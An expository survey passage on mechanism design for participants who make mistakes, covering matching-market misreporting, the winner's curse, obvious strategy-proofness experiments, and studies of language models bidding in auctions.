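Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, observed students' choices instead of relying on their own accounts. In 2017 they gave 1,714 medical students a practice match, shortly after the students had submitted their real lists. Each student ranked five imaginary hospital programmes and received a gift card worth up to $50, depending on where they matched. The practice match used the same procedure as the real one, and students had a chance of matching with any of the programmes. Even so, 23% did not rank the programmes in order of the gift cards' value.

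Misreporting in this experiment was related to students' reasoning ability, their overconfidence, the advice they had received and the imaginary test score they had been given. It was also related to whether they trusted real hospital programmes to rank applicants on merit, which shouldn't matter because an honest list is best however the programmes rank people.

Some false lists may not be mistakes. A student who would be very disappointed to miss their first choice might prefer to put a realistic option first. Deferred acceptance isn't strategy-proof for this student, who cares about how high they ranked the place they get as well as which place it is. In that case the student understands the rules, but the designer has made a wrong assumption about what students want.

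### False rankings that cost nothing

Many of these false lists made no difference to the applicant. A student with no chance of a scholarship loses nothing by failing to ask for one. *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023) compares three studies that looked for applicants who turned down free money in this way. The last column shows how many would have got a different place if they had corrected their list and nobody else had. It gives a range because nobody knows how high they would have ranked the cheaper option.

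| | Applicants who could make the mistake | Made it | Got a different place because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, universities | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 669 to 1,479 |
| Australia, universities and colleges | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 14 to 201 |
| Israel, psychology | 672 | 130 (19%) | 3 to 10 |

The Israeli total is lower than 704 because it counts people who applied in both years only once.

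In Australia, the mistake was to apply for a course at full fees, typically about A$17,000 a year, without also applying for the same course at the subsidised rate of about A$7,000. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic ‘Mistakes’*, found that as applicants revised their lists over several months, more left out a subsidised course, but fewer were worse off for doing so. Apparently they dropped courses they had no chance of getting into and were more careful about the rest.

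Artemov and colleagues also proved that in a large enough market, almost every applicant could make such a mistake and the final assignment would still be close to the one that honest lists would produce. For example, if your exam score is 70 and you can predict that a college will admit nobody below 90, you lose nothing by leaving that college off your list. The proof assumes that applicants know their own scores and avoid mistakes that are likely to harm them much. It doesn't cover systems such as New York's, where a lottery held after people apply breaks ties and many schools remain within reach.

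These results are reassuring, but the table includes only mistakes that researchers can detect. For example, they can't tell when a student lists their second-favourite programme first. And although Hungarian applicants made fewer mistakes when more was at stake, the average mistake in 2013 still cost $114 to $365.

Harmless omissions can also mislead governments. A student who never lists selective colleges because they expect to be rejected may seem uninterested in them. In simulations by Artemov and colleagues, assuming that applicants would submit the same lists after a reform gave the wrong prediction for up to 40% of them. The error fell to 4.5% when the researchers inferred preferences only from colleges within each applicant's reach.

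False lists do more damage in some other systems. *Too smart for their own good* studied a new procedure for assigning medical interns in Israel, whose designers had given up strict strategy-proofness to make the assignments more efficient. Honesty was still the best policy for most interns, but so many tried to game the procedure that it produced almost none of the expected benefit. The researchers then showed interns conclusive evidence that most would have done much better by being honest, but this had only a minor effect on what interns did the next time.

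### The winner's curse

So far, everyone has known what the options are worth to them. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. The classic example is an auction for the right to drill for oil. Each company estimates how much oil there is, and the company with the highest estimate usually wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high. A winner who hasn't allowed for this may pay more than the oil is worth, which economists call the winner's curse.

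Suppose an oil field is worth 100, and three companies estimate its value at 90, 100 and 110. Each bids 5 less than its estimate to leave room for profit. In a first-price auction, the third company wins, pays its bid of 105 and loses 5. It made its estimate as carefully as the others did, but it should have bid less to allow for the fact that winning would mean both rivals had made lower estimates.

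The necessary allowance grows with the number of bidders. If each estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 12 below the true value to 12 above it, the highest of n estimates is too high by an average of

12 − 24/(n + 1)

| Bidders | Average error of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 11 | 10 |

More competition should therefore make bidders more cautious about their estimates. When bidders know their own values, more rivals should instead lead them to bid closer to full value, as in the earlier first-price auction. People seem to bid more aggressively against more rivals even when they have to estimate the value. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, review experiments in which inexperienced bidders regularly lost money. Bidders with some experience made a profit in small groups, but bid more aggressively in larger ones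 and lost money again.

A second-price auction doesn't solve the problem. You can no longer just bid what the item is worth to you, because you would need to know the other bidders' estimates to work out its value.

### Mechanisms that need several steps of reasoning

In some mechanisms, participants must predict how others would respond to a situation that should never arise. The economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo published a famous family of these mechanisms in 1988, which help when both parties to a contract know something that a court can't check.

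Suppose a buyer has ordered a machine that will be worth either 14 or 10 to them, depending on its quality. The buyer and seller will both see the quality, and they want the price to equal the machine's value. They could agree to the following rules.

1. The buyer says whether the quality is high or low. If the buyer says "high", they pay 14 and the game ends.
2. If the buyer says "low", the seller can accept a price of 10, which ends the game, or challenge the claim.
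3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 20 and can then buy the machine for 13. If the buyer does so, the seller receives the 13 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale and the seller has to pay a fine of 20 too.

The mechanism works because a buyer who has already paid the fine will still pay 13 for a machine worth 14, but not for one worth 10. A seller who challenges a lie therefore gets 33, which is better than accepting 10, while a seller who challenges an honest buyer loses 20. So the seller challenges only lies. A buyer who lies about a good machine loses 19, whereas one who tells the truth breaks even. The buyer therefore tells the truth, nobody pays a fine, and the price equals the machine's value.

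The argument depends on what each side believes about the other. After a lie, the seller should challenge only if there is at least a 57% chance that the buyer will then buy the machine. A buyer who is angry about the fine might refuse, which costs the buyer only 1 but leaves the seller 53 worse off. The buyer can gain 4 by lying if the seller is too nervous to challenge, and lying pays on average if the chance of a challenge is below 17%. So the buyer must be rational and must also expect the seller to trust in the buyer's rationality.

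A tiny doubt about quality also breaks the argument. Suppose each side tests the machine privately, each test is right 99% of the time, and high and low quality are equally likely beforehand. If buyers always reported their test honestly, a seller who heard "low" would conclude that the buyer's test had come out low. If the seller's own test had come out high, the two results would cancel out, and the machine would be worth 12 on average. The buyer would refuse to pay 13 for it, so the seller wouldn't risk a challenge. But then a buyer whose test came out high could safely say "low" and pay 10 for a machine that is almost certainly worth 14. Honest reporting therefore can't be an equilibrium, and the same reasoning applies even if the tests are wrong only one time in a million.

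Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues proved in 2012 that arbitrarily small doubts of this kind stop Moore and Repullo's mechanism from producing even approximately honest reports, and also create equilibria with outcomes the designer didn't want. They showed that such unwanted equilibria threaten every multi-stage mechanism that aims at a goal ordinary Nash equilibrium can't guarantee.

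Laboratory tests have found both weaknesses. In 2018 Aghion, Ernst Fehr and two colleagues reported that many buyers lied even when both sides knew exactly what the item was worth. Many of these buyers expected to profit from lying because they doubted that their partners would respond rationally. Buyers lied more often, and kept doing so for longer, when there was a little uncertainty about the value. Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening found in 2021 that large fines led buyers to retaliate against sellers who had challenged them with good reason. Sellers who fear retaliation are less likely to challenge a lie, which makes lying safer.

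### Errors that stay small, cancel out or fade

Small errors in a second-price auction cost very little, because the average loss grows with the square of the error. When the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40, overbidding by 4 costs 0.2 on average, and overbidding by 1 costs about 0.01.

Errors can also cancel out if everyone makes the same one. If you and your rival value an item at 20 and 22 and both bid 4 too much, the bids are 24 and 26, and your rival, who values it more, still wins. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions* found signs of this in Kagel and Levin's 1993 data. People overbid as often at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, but the item went more reliably to the person who valued it most, because people overbid by more similar amounts. This helps a designer who cares only about who gets the item, but the winner in this example still pays 24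 for something worth 22.

Practice helps most when people can see the results of their mistakes. Someone who overpays for an oil field eventually finds out, but a student who left a scholarship off their list never learns whether they would have got it. Most people also enter a residency match only once, so they depend on advice from others, who may have misunderstood the rules themselves.

### Strategy-proof rules with bad equilibria

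A strategy-proof mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone is honest, but it may have others. Novikov distinguishes partial implementation, in which at least one equilibrium gives the outcome the designer wants, from full implementation, in which every equilibrium does. Strategy-proofness ensures only partial implementation. Theorists have often ignored the other equilibria, arguing that nobody has a reason to play a strategy that never does better than honesty and sometimes does worse. The experiments suggest that people do play such strategies.

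Artemov and colleagues give an example for deferred acceptance, based on one by Alvin Roth. Three applicants compete for three colleges with one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Hill | Lake | Moor |
| Emil | Lake | Hill | Moor |
| Farah | Lake | Hill | Moor |

Lake gives priority to Dina, then Farah, then Emil. Hill gives priority to Emil, then Farah, then Dina. Suppose Farah assumes she has no chance at Lake or Hill and lists only Moor. Dina then gets Hill and Emil gets Lake, although Farah has higher priority than Dina at Hill and higher priority than Emil at Lake.

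Farah can't gain by being honest. If she applied to Lake, she would displace Emil. Emil would then apply to Hill and displace Dina, who would apply to Lake and displace Farah. Farah would apply to Hill next, but Hill would keep Emil, and she would end up at Moor anyway. Her false list is therefore part of an equilibrium, even though it produces an assignment that deferred acceptance is supposed to prevent.

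Economists call a rule "bossy" if someone can change other people's results without changing their own, as Farah does. The second-price auction is bossy too, because the second-highest bidder can change the price the winner pays. Velez and Brown (2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, asked which equilibria could arise among people who make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones, as in quantal response equilibrium. They considered play that follows this pattern as it approaches an equilibrium.

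This test rules out some bad equilibria. In the earlier second-price auction, a bidder who valued the item at 10 bid 0, while one who valued it at 6 bid 20, won and paid nothing. But no bid is better for the first bidder than bidding 10, so under this test they must bid 10 at least as often as any other amount. The second bidder then risks losing money by bidding 20, because they will sometimes pay 10 for an item they value at 6.

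Other bad equilibria do survive. Suppose both bidders know each other's values and must bid in whole numbers. The bidder who values the item at 6 will lose with any bid from 0 to 9, so has no reason to bid an honest 6 rather than 2. If this bidder picks one of these ten bids at random, the bidder who values the item more still wins, but the average price is 4.5 instead of 6. The seller would lose a quarter of the expected revenue, although neither bidder is making a costly mistake.

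Uncertainty can remove this problem. If the second bidder thinks the rival's value could be anything from 0 to 10, she might miss a chance to buy the item for 3 by bidding 2, so honesty has an advantage. Velez and Brown think this is why experimenters often find that strategy-proof mechanisms work better when participants know less about each other. They proved that a strategy-proof rule in which participants report their preferences directly is safe from such bad equilibria, whatever the participants know about each other, if and only if it isn't bossy.

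## Mechanisms designed for participants who make mistakes

A designer who can't count on participants to maximise utility perfectly can look for rules that are easier to follow, or for rules that still produce the right outcome when some people make mistakes. Work on easier rules began with the laboratory finding that people overbid in sealed second-price auctions, but much less in auctions where the price rises openly. This was puzzling because the best strategy is essentially the same in both.

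### When the best choice is obvious

Li explained the difference with a stricter kind of dominance. Take any point at which a participant could first depart from a strategy. The strategy is obviously dominant if the best result of departing there is no better than the worst result of sticking to it:

max u(departing) ≤ min u(sticking to the strategy)

Both the maximum and the minimum cover everything the other participants and chance might do. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever their type.

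Suppose a bidder values an item at 10. In a sealed second-price auction, they submit one bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps and bidders drop out when they choose. The bidder who remains wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out.

| Decision | Worst result of honesty | Best result of departing |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid: 10, or depart by bidding 11 | Loses and gains 0 | Wins at a price of 1 and gains 9 |
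| Clock at 6: stay in until 10, or depart by quitting now | Quits at 10 and gains 0 | Gains 0 |
| Clock at 10: quit, or depart by staying in | Gains 0 | Quits a little later and gains 0 |

The clock auction passes and the sealed auction fails. The first row may look unfair, since a bid of 10 would also have won at a price of 1. But the bidder can notice this only by comparing the two bids separately for each possible rival bid, which the clock auction doesn't require.

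Li proved that the definition captures exactly this. Imagine someone who knows what each choice can lead to, but can't work out how the results of different choices are connected. In each of the two games below, you choose left or right and another player chooses up or down. The numbers are your prizes.

| | Game 1: up | Game 1: down | Game 2: up | Game 2: down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
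| Right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Left is dominant in the first game but not in the second, where right is better if the other player chooses down. Someone who knows only that left gives 4 or 2 and right gives 3 or 1 can't tell the two games apart. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if it is dominant in every game that this person could confuse with the one being played.

Such a person could mistake a second-price auction for a third-price auction, because in both the winner pays no more than their own bid and the losers pay nothing. In a third-price auction, bidding more than the item is worth to you can be profitable. If you value the item at 10 and your rivals bid 12 and 4, you can bid 13, win, and pay 4.

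Li also proved that OSP mechanisms produce exactly the outcomes that a designer can achieve by making each participant only promises that the participant could catch the designer breaking. Suppose an item is worth 10 to you. In a second-price auction, an auctioneer who sees your sealed bid of 10 could invent a rival bid of 9.99 to raise the price you pay, so you should bid less if you suspect this. An auctioneer could also invent rivals in a clock auction, but your best strategy would still be to quit at 10.

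### Tests with auctions and prizes

Li tested the theory on 144 students in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of either a sealed-bid or a clock auction, then ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant in which the winner also paid a random surcharge of up to $3. The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid their true value.

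| | Sealed, rounds 1–5 | Clock, rounds 1–5 | Sealed, rounds 6–10 | Clock, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rules | $8.04 | $3.19 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With surcharge | $3.99 | $1.83 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These are large errors, since the winner of an honest auction would have made about $4 on average.

The students also shared out four cash prizes. In one version they took turns picking a prize. In the other they submitted ranked lists, and a computer picked for them in the same turn order. The prizes went to the wrong people in 7% of games with turns and 36% of games with lists. Li later ran a single round with 404 students and prizes twelve times as large, but the higher stakes didn't reduce the errors, and the rates were 8% and 40%.

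The usual models of imperfect play don't explain these results. A level-k player may misjudge how others will bid but responds optimally to that belief, and honest bidding is an optimal response whatever the others do. Quantal response equilibrium allows for mistakes, but Li's simulations suggest that standard versions predict larger errors with the clock than with sealed bids.

### Watching the clock and using it

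Unlike bidders in a sealed auction, bidders in a clock auction watch the price rise, can act while it rises, and see rivals drop out. Only the ability to act during the auction makes honest bidding obviously dominant. In 2017, experimenters in Berlin repeated Li's auctions and added three formats that separated these features. In one, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play them out, without being able to act.

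After the first three rounds, about half of the clock auction's advantage came from merely watching a clock, and almost 40% came from seeing rivals drop out during live bidding. Acting while the price rose accounted for only 12%, which was not statistically significant. In the ordinary sealed auction, about 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1. In every other format, including the others with sealed bids, fewer than 20% did.

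Li's theory did better in the first round, when bids were wrong by an average of €6 to €10 with live clocks and €12 to €15 with sealed bids. But by the second round, sealed bidders who had watched a clock were doing better than the live bidders had done in the first. People seem to learn the best strategy mainly from seeing clearly how an auction turned out. A family that ranks schools only once can't learn this way unless the organisers offer a practice run. The first-round result, which favours Li's theory, is the relevant one for people who get no practice.

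### Many easy decisions

An OSP mechanism often replaces one hard decision with many easy ones, and each is another chance to make a mistake. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024), Brown, Stephenson and Velez asked pairs of students to divide 20 units of a good, as two teaching assistants might divide 20 hours of tutoring. Each student had an ideal amount and lost a point for every unit above or below it.

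The goal is to divide 20 units between two people by the uniform rule, which starts at 10 each. If one person wants more than 10 and the other wants less, the split moves until one of them reaches their ideal. Ideals of 17 and 5, for example, lead to 15 and 5. If both want more than 10, or both want less, they get 10 each. When people report their ideal amounts, honesty is a dominant strategy. In the obviously strategy-proof (OSP) version, the split moves one unit at a time and either person can stop it, so nobody reports an amount.

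| Version | Pairs that reached the intended split |
|---|---|
| Both report at once | 48.7% |
| One reports after seeing the other's report | 53.9% |
| One unit at a time (OSP) | 43.8% |
| Both report at once, with live feedback | 73.6% |

The OSP version did no better than simple reports. Some splits required seven correct decisions from each person. If people get each decision right 95% of the time, the chance of getting all fourteen right is 49%. Students nearly always continued correctly when they were heading towards their ideal amount, but they got only 57% of opening moves right, and 61% of decisions once they had reached their ideal and needed to stop. Simple reports also allow more room for error. If the ideals are 3 and 4, any two reports of 10 or less give the correct split.

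In the most successful version, students could see each other's current report and what each of their own possible reports would earn, and could revise their own until time ran out. This version is not OSP. It worked because 88% of students ended up with a best response to the other student's report, compared with 71% without feedback. Being in pairs and knowing each other's ideal amounts must have made the feedback easier to use. But Brown and colleagues note that school and college admissions in Wake County, North Carolina, and Inner Mongolia have given applicants similar feedback.

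An OSP mechanism did better in an experiment reported in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026). Each person in a group of five held one of five objects arranged in a line, like offices ordered by size, and liked objects less the further they were from their favourite. The experiment compared two ways of swapping. In top trading cycles, everyone points to the owner of the object they want most, and people who form a closed loop trade. In the Crawler, neighbours swap whenever both want to. Participants either submitted a ranked list or chose step by step. Only the step-by-step Crawler is OSP, because each participant just decides whether to stop or move on to the next object.

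| | Ranked lists | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles | 86% | 80% |
| Crawler | 81% | 93% |

The figures are the share of the value of honest play that each version achieved. Working step by step made top trading cycles slightly worse, so the step-by-step format alone can't explain the Crawler's success. In the OSP version, 94% of first choices were honest, but only 63% of plays were honest throughout, slightly fewer than the 66% for top trading cycles with lists. Mistakes after the first step apparently did less damage than in the rationing experiment. Each version had only two sessions, and the difference between 93% and 86% is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for people in the same session behaving alike.

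### What obvious strategy-proofness rules out

Many useful rules have no OSP version, and Li proves this for top trading cycles. Suppose Gil, Hana and Ivo each own an object and prefer both of the others' objects to their own. Someone has to make the first real choice. Suppose it is Gil, who wants Hana's object most and Ivo's second. If Gil is honest, Hana and Ivo may want each other's objects, leaving Gil with his own. If he pretends to prefer Ivo's object, Ivo may want Gil's, and Gil will get his second choice. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty. The same argument applies to anyone else who chooses first, so no order of questions can help. The Crawler avoids this problem only because its participants' preferences follow the line.

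Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved a similar result for stable matching. A matching of students to schools is stable if no student misses out on a school they prefer while it admits someone with lower priority or leaves a place empty. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching. In the earlier example, Ana wanted North, then South, then West. If she lists North first, she could end up at West, which she likes less than the place at South she could get by listing South first. So deferred acceptance with ranked lists isn't OSP, and they proved that for some school priorities no other procedure for finding stable matchings is either. An OSP version exists in special cases. For instance, if every school ranks the students in the same order, students can take turns to choose.

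Requiring OSP in auctions sometimes reduces the achievable value by only a limited amount. When a seller has several items that are substitutes and the bidders' values are independent, some OSP mechanism always achieves at least half of the highest possible expected value. Li also points out that the definition of OSP covers only one kind of difficulty. Every multiple-choice maths test has an obviously dominant strategy, which is to give the right answers, but working out those answers can still be hard.

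### Simpler beliefs

*Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Jiangtao Li, 2018) relaxes strategy-proofness, whereas Shengwu Li's obvious strategy-proofness tightens it. In a strategically simple mechanism, participants may need to think about what the others want, but not about what the others believe. They assume only that nobody will choose an option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

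In the sale of Erika's piano to Peter, the amount each thinks it is worth is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. If the price is halfway between their offers, Erika has to guess Peter's offer, which depends on his guess about hers, and so on. The only strategy-proof mechanisms that balance the budget and let either side refuse are those in which the designer sets a price without consulting them.

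Suppose the designer sets a price of $700 but allows Erika to lower it before Peter decides. Peter's choice is easy, because he should buy if the piano is worth more to him than the price. If Erika values the piano at $200, keeping the price at $700 gives her a 30% chance of gaining $500, or $150 on average. Lowering it to $600 gives her a 40% chance of gaining $400, or $160 on average. She will lower the price, and Peter will now buy the piano if he values it at $650. But Erika has to estimate how much Peter values the piano and trust that he will accept a price below that value. Her trust might sometimes be misplaced, since people reject low offers in the ultimatum game.

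The gain is larger in voting. A voting rule that could select any of three or more options is strategy-proof only if one person dictates the result. A committee could instead let its chair choose two options and then decide between them by majority vote. The members should vote honestly, and the chair only has to guess which option they prefer. Börgers and Li proved that under fairly mild conditions every strategically simple mechanism has a related structure, in which one participant decides the outcome if each participant's strategies are restricted in certain ways. Which participant decides may depend on the restriction.

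### Designing for a particular kind of mistake

In 2019 Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano examined which goals a mechanism can achieve with level-k reasoners, whatever their levels. If the designer wants one specific outcome for each combination of types, the goal must meet the weaker of the two honesty conditions described at the start, that honest reports are best on average if everyone else is honest. The same condition applies to ideal maximisers in equilibrium, so the designer gains little from level-k reasoners' mistakes.

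*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) found that, in a wide range of models, a mechanism's outcomes must make it unattractive for participants to imitate another type, even if they have mistaken beliefs about each other. If every prediction of the model leads to the intended outcome, a participant who imitates another type gets the outcome meant for that type. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that no unsubsidised mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade therefore also covers many participants who are less than fully rational.

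A designer who will accept any of several outcomes can drop the condition, because participants who expect different outcomes can then have different reasons to cooperate. The designer can also drop it if participants don't notice that imitation would benefit them. In cursed equilibrium, for example, people underestimate how much others' actions reveal about what those others know, as victims of the winner's curse do. A mechanism that relied on such mistakes would fail once its participants understood it.

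Other models change the assumptions about what participants want instead of what they expect. De Clippel's 2014 paper *Behavioral Implementation* drops utility functions altogether. Someone might pick the cheaper of two wines, but switch to the other when a third, more expensive wine is added to the list. No utility function fits both choices. De Clippel instead considers each participant's menu, which is the set of outcomes they can reach given what everyone else does. In equilibrium, each participant would pick the actual outcome from their own menu. A designer can achieve a goal only if there are menus from which everybody picks the intended outcome, and from which somebody would pick something else if that outcome were no longer the right one. The designer therefore has to know how people choose from each menu, and adding an option that nobody picks could change the result.

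*Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021) shows that even the revelation principle can fail when people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give distorted weights to probabilities. They may accept either of two gambles but reject a random mixture of them. A machine that plays their strategies for them can turn separate gambles into a mixture, so people who were content with the original rules may want to lie to the machine. The principle holds again if a mediator first sends each participant a suitable private message.

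### Tolerating mistakes of any kind

Kfir Eliaz's 2002 theory of fault-tolerant implementation makes no assumption about the mistakes. Up to k participants may do anything, and nobody knows who they are. The others must have strategies that remain best whatever the faulty ones do.

For example, suppose five engineers have all seen whether a bridge is safe, and the mayor follows the majority of their reports. If one engineer reports at random, the other four can still be honest. Each knows that at least three of the others will report honestly, which is already a majority, so lying would not change the result. If the mayor required unanimity, one faulty engineer could block the decision. But majority rule also has an equilibrium in which all five lie, since no single engineer could change the result. Eliaz showed how to remove such equilibria, provided that all n participants know the relevant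 facts, the goal meets two further conditions, and k is less than n/2 − 1. With ten participants, that allows three faulty ones. Overbidding in the second-price auctions described earlier was far more common than his theorem allows.

Velez and Brown allow for mistakes by every participant. Their guarantee for rules that aren't bossy, described in the previous section, requires only that play is close to an equilibrium and that honest reports are at least as common as they would be if people reported at random. Their list of safe rules is very different from Li's.

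| Rule | Does an OSP version exist? | Do Velez and Brown guarantee the direct version? |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | Yes, the clock auction | No |
| Top trading cycles | Not in general | Yes |
| Deferred acceptance | Only for some priorities | No |
| Uniform rule | Yes | Yes |

A designer who worries that people can't reason case by case should therefore avoid top trading cycles, but one who expects noisy play near equilibrium can use it. The second-price auction can fail the second designer even when no bidder could do any harm alone. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 6 and 6, and know this. The price stays at 6 if one of the lower bidders bids 2, but it falls to 2 if both do, and neither of them loses anything by bidding low.

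The rationing experiment shows why a theoretical guarantee may not be enough. The uniform rule is the only one in the table that passes both tests. In the direct version, 35% of reports were honest, compared with the 5% expected if reports had been random. But only 47% of pairs reached an equilibrium, so the guarantee didn't apply to most of them, and fewer than half got the intended split.

### Changing the rules or explaining them better

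A designer can also keep the old rules and explain them better. This preserves their guarantees, such as stability, and avoids the practical difficulties of step-by-step mechanisms. A clock auction needs all its bidders present at once, and a school system that questioned thousands of families in turn would take a very long time.

Simply telling people to be honest doesn't achieve much, as the Israeli psychology match showed. People also have some reason to be sceptical of this advice. Li mentions that Google's advertising material appeared to imply that one of its auctions was strategy-proof when it wasn't.

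Explanations may work better if they help people see for themselves why honesty is best. Chernulich and colleagues cite an experiment published in 2025 by Peter Katuščák and Thomas Kittsteiner, in which making case-by-case reasoning easier led to more honest reports. Instructions for a second-price auction could say: "The other bids set a price that you can't affect. Tell us the most you would pay, and we will buy the item for you if the price is lower." The rules are the same, but this wording makes it clear that overbidding means agreeing to pay more than the item is worth to you.

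The Berlin results suggest that designers could also keep the rules as they are, let people practise and show them clearly what happened. But neither practice nor a good explanation helps a bidder who suspects that the auctioneer will invent a rival bid. The clock auction helps that bidder in a way sealed bids can't, because quitting at 10 is the best strategy even if the suspicion is correct.

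## AI agents as bidders and applicants

Economists simplify auctions and school-matching procedures because people make mistakes in them. AI agents might not need these simplifications, or might need different ones because they make different mistakes. In three studies published or revised in 2026, researchers tested language models in the kinds of auctions and matching procedures previously tested on people. Many of the models date from 2024 and 2025, but the older ones are still informative because they make enough mistakes to show what causes them.

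### Five models in seven auctions

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; revised September 2026) tested five models in seven kinds of auction. OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) were ordinary large models. GPT-5-mini (August 2025) was a reasoning model, and Llama 3 8B (2024) was a small open model. Each auction had three bidders, all running the same model and told to maximise expected profit.

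To compare different auctions, the researchers divided the average error by the average correct bid:

scaled deviation = 100 × (average of |bid − correct bid|) / (average correct bid)

The correct bid is the bidder's value for the item in a second-price or clock auction, and the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value the item at 30 and 20, and bid 27 and 21. Their errors average 2 and the correct bids average 25, so the scaled deviation is 2/25, or 8%.

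The table gives results in per cent. "Related values" means the bidders' values share a component, and a dash means there were fewer than ten usable bids.

| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
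| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, rivals' exits hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Clock, rivals' exits shown | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

The human figures are approximate because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from published summaries, such as the share of people who overbid, and because the original experiments had varying numbers of bidders.

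GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory prescribes whenever bidders knew what the item was worth to them. It has no results for clock auctions, which help bidders who can't work out the best strategy, because it stated that strategy outright and never completed the price-by-price questions.

The older models' errors often went in the opposite direction from people's. In second-price auctions, people who bid incorrectly usually bid too much. GPT-4o's incorrect bids were too low 81% of the time, and Gemini's always were. Only Claude tended to err as people do, with about two thirds of its incorrect bids too high.

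Even so, judged by their errors, GPT-4o and people did worse on the same auction in eight of the ten possible pairs of private-value auctions. Claude and Gemini showed similar agreement with people on the auctions for which there were enough data, while Llama's order of difficulty was the reverse. The ordinary large models also did better in clock auctions than with sealed bids, as people do. In a simulated online marketplace, GPT-4o bidders placed the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, but in only 2 of 30 where a late bid would extend the auction. Real bidders also bid late more often on eBay, where auctions had fixed endings, than in Amazon's early auctions, which late bids extended.

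Shah and colleagues therefore suggest using such models to screen new auction rules before testing them on people. Their GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, against roughly $15,000 for a comparable human study.

### The same habit in every auction

The agreement about difficulty may come from models using a strategy suited to another kind of auction, rather than from shared difficulty. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) asked the same three ordinary large models, plus Google's open Gemma 3 27B from 2025, to write a short plan before each bid. The most common plan in the second-price auction was to bid a little below the item's value to leave a profit. That is sensible when winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction it can only lose the bidder a profitable purchase.

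GPT-4o applied this plan whatever the rules were. It intended to bid below its value in 66% of first-price plans, 68% of second-price plans and 60% of third-price plans, and its bids averaged 82% to 88% of its value under each rule. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the value in a first-price auction, the full value in a second-price auction and twice the value in a third-price auction. GPT-4o's average bids were therefore above equilibrium in first-price auctions and below it in the other two.

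Such a habit can also reproduce the human order of difficulty. A bidder who always offered 85% of the item's value would have a scaled deviation of 27.5% in the first-price auction and 15% in the second-price auction. It would seem to find first-price auctions harder, although it bids the same way in both. Any fixed share above 80% gives the same order, and a lower share reverses it. A bidder who always offered 45% of the value would have deviations of 32.5% and 55%, close to Llama's 38% and 55%. So a designer shouldn't assume that the same rules are hard for models and people, or that their order of difficulty will also match in a new auction.

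The models made their error in the plans themselves. When a plan named an amount, the actual bid nearly always matched it, whereas GPT-5.4 mini often failed to follow its own stated beliefs in the matrix games described earlier. Claude 3.5 Haiku called the auction "first-price" in 19% of its plans under the ordinary second-price rules. The models seem to have retrieved a familiar strategy without checking that it suited the rules, which is close to what Teo predicts.

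### Clocks and hints

Zhu and colleagues then tried to correct the bids. Values ranged from $0 to $49, and the table shows the average difference between bid and value in dollars. In the clock auction, bidders could not see when their rivals dropped out.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

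These averages understate Claude's errors because its overbids and underbids partly cancelled out. Its sealed bids were typically about $2 too high or too low. The clock auction, which is obviously strategy-proof, helped most where the sealed bids were worst. It worked even when a model couldn't explain it, as Claude dropped out about equally close to its value whether or not its plan included the rule for when to quit.

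But in a clock auction with 50-cent steps, an agent that values an item at $40 has to answer about 80 questions. So Zhu and colleagues also tried keeping the sealed bid and adding a few sentences to the rules. The next table gives the average size of the error, in dollars, across all four models.

| Added or changed text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The results of winning and of losing, laid out in turn | 3.20 | 1.29 |
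| Your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| All bidders are rational, and all of them know it | 3.16 | 2.13 |
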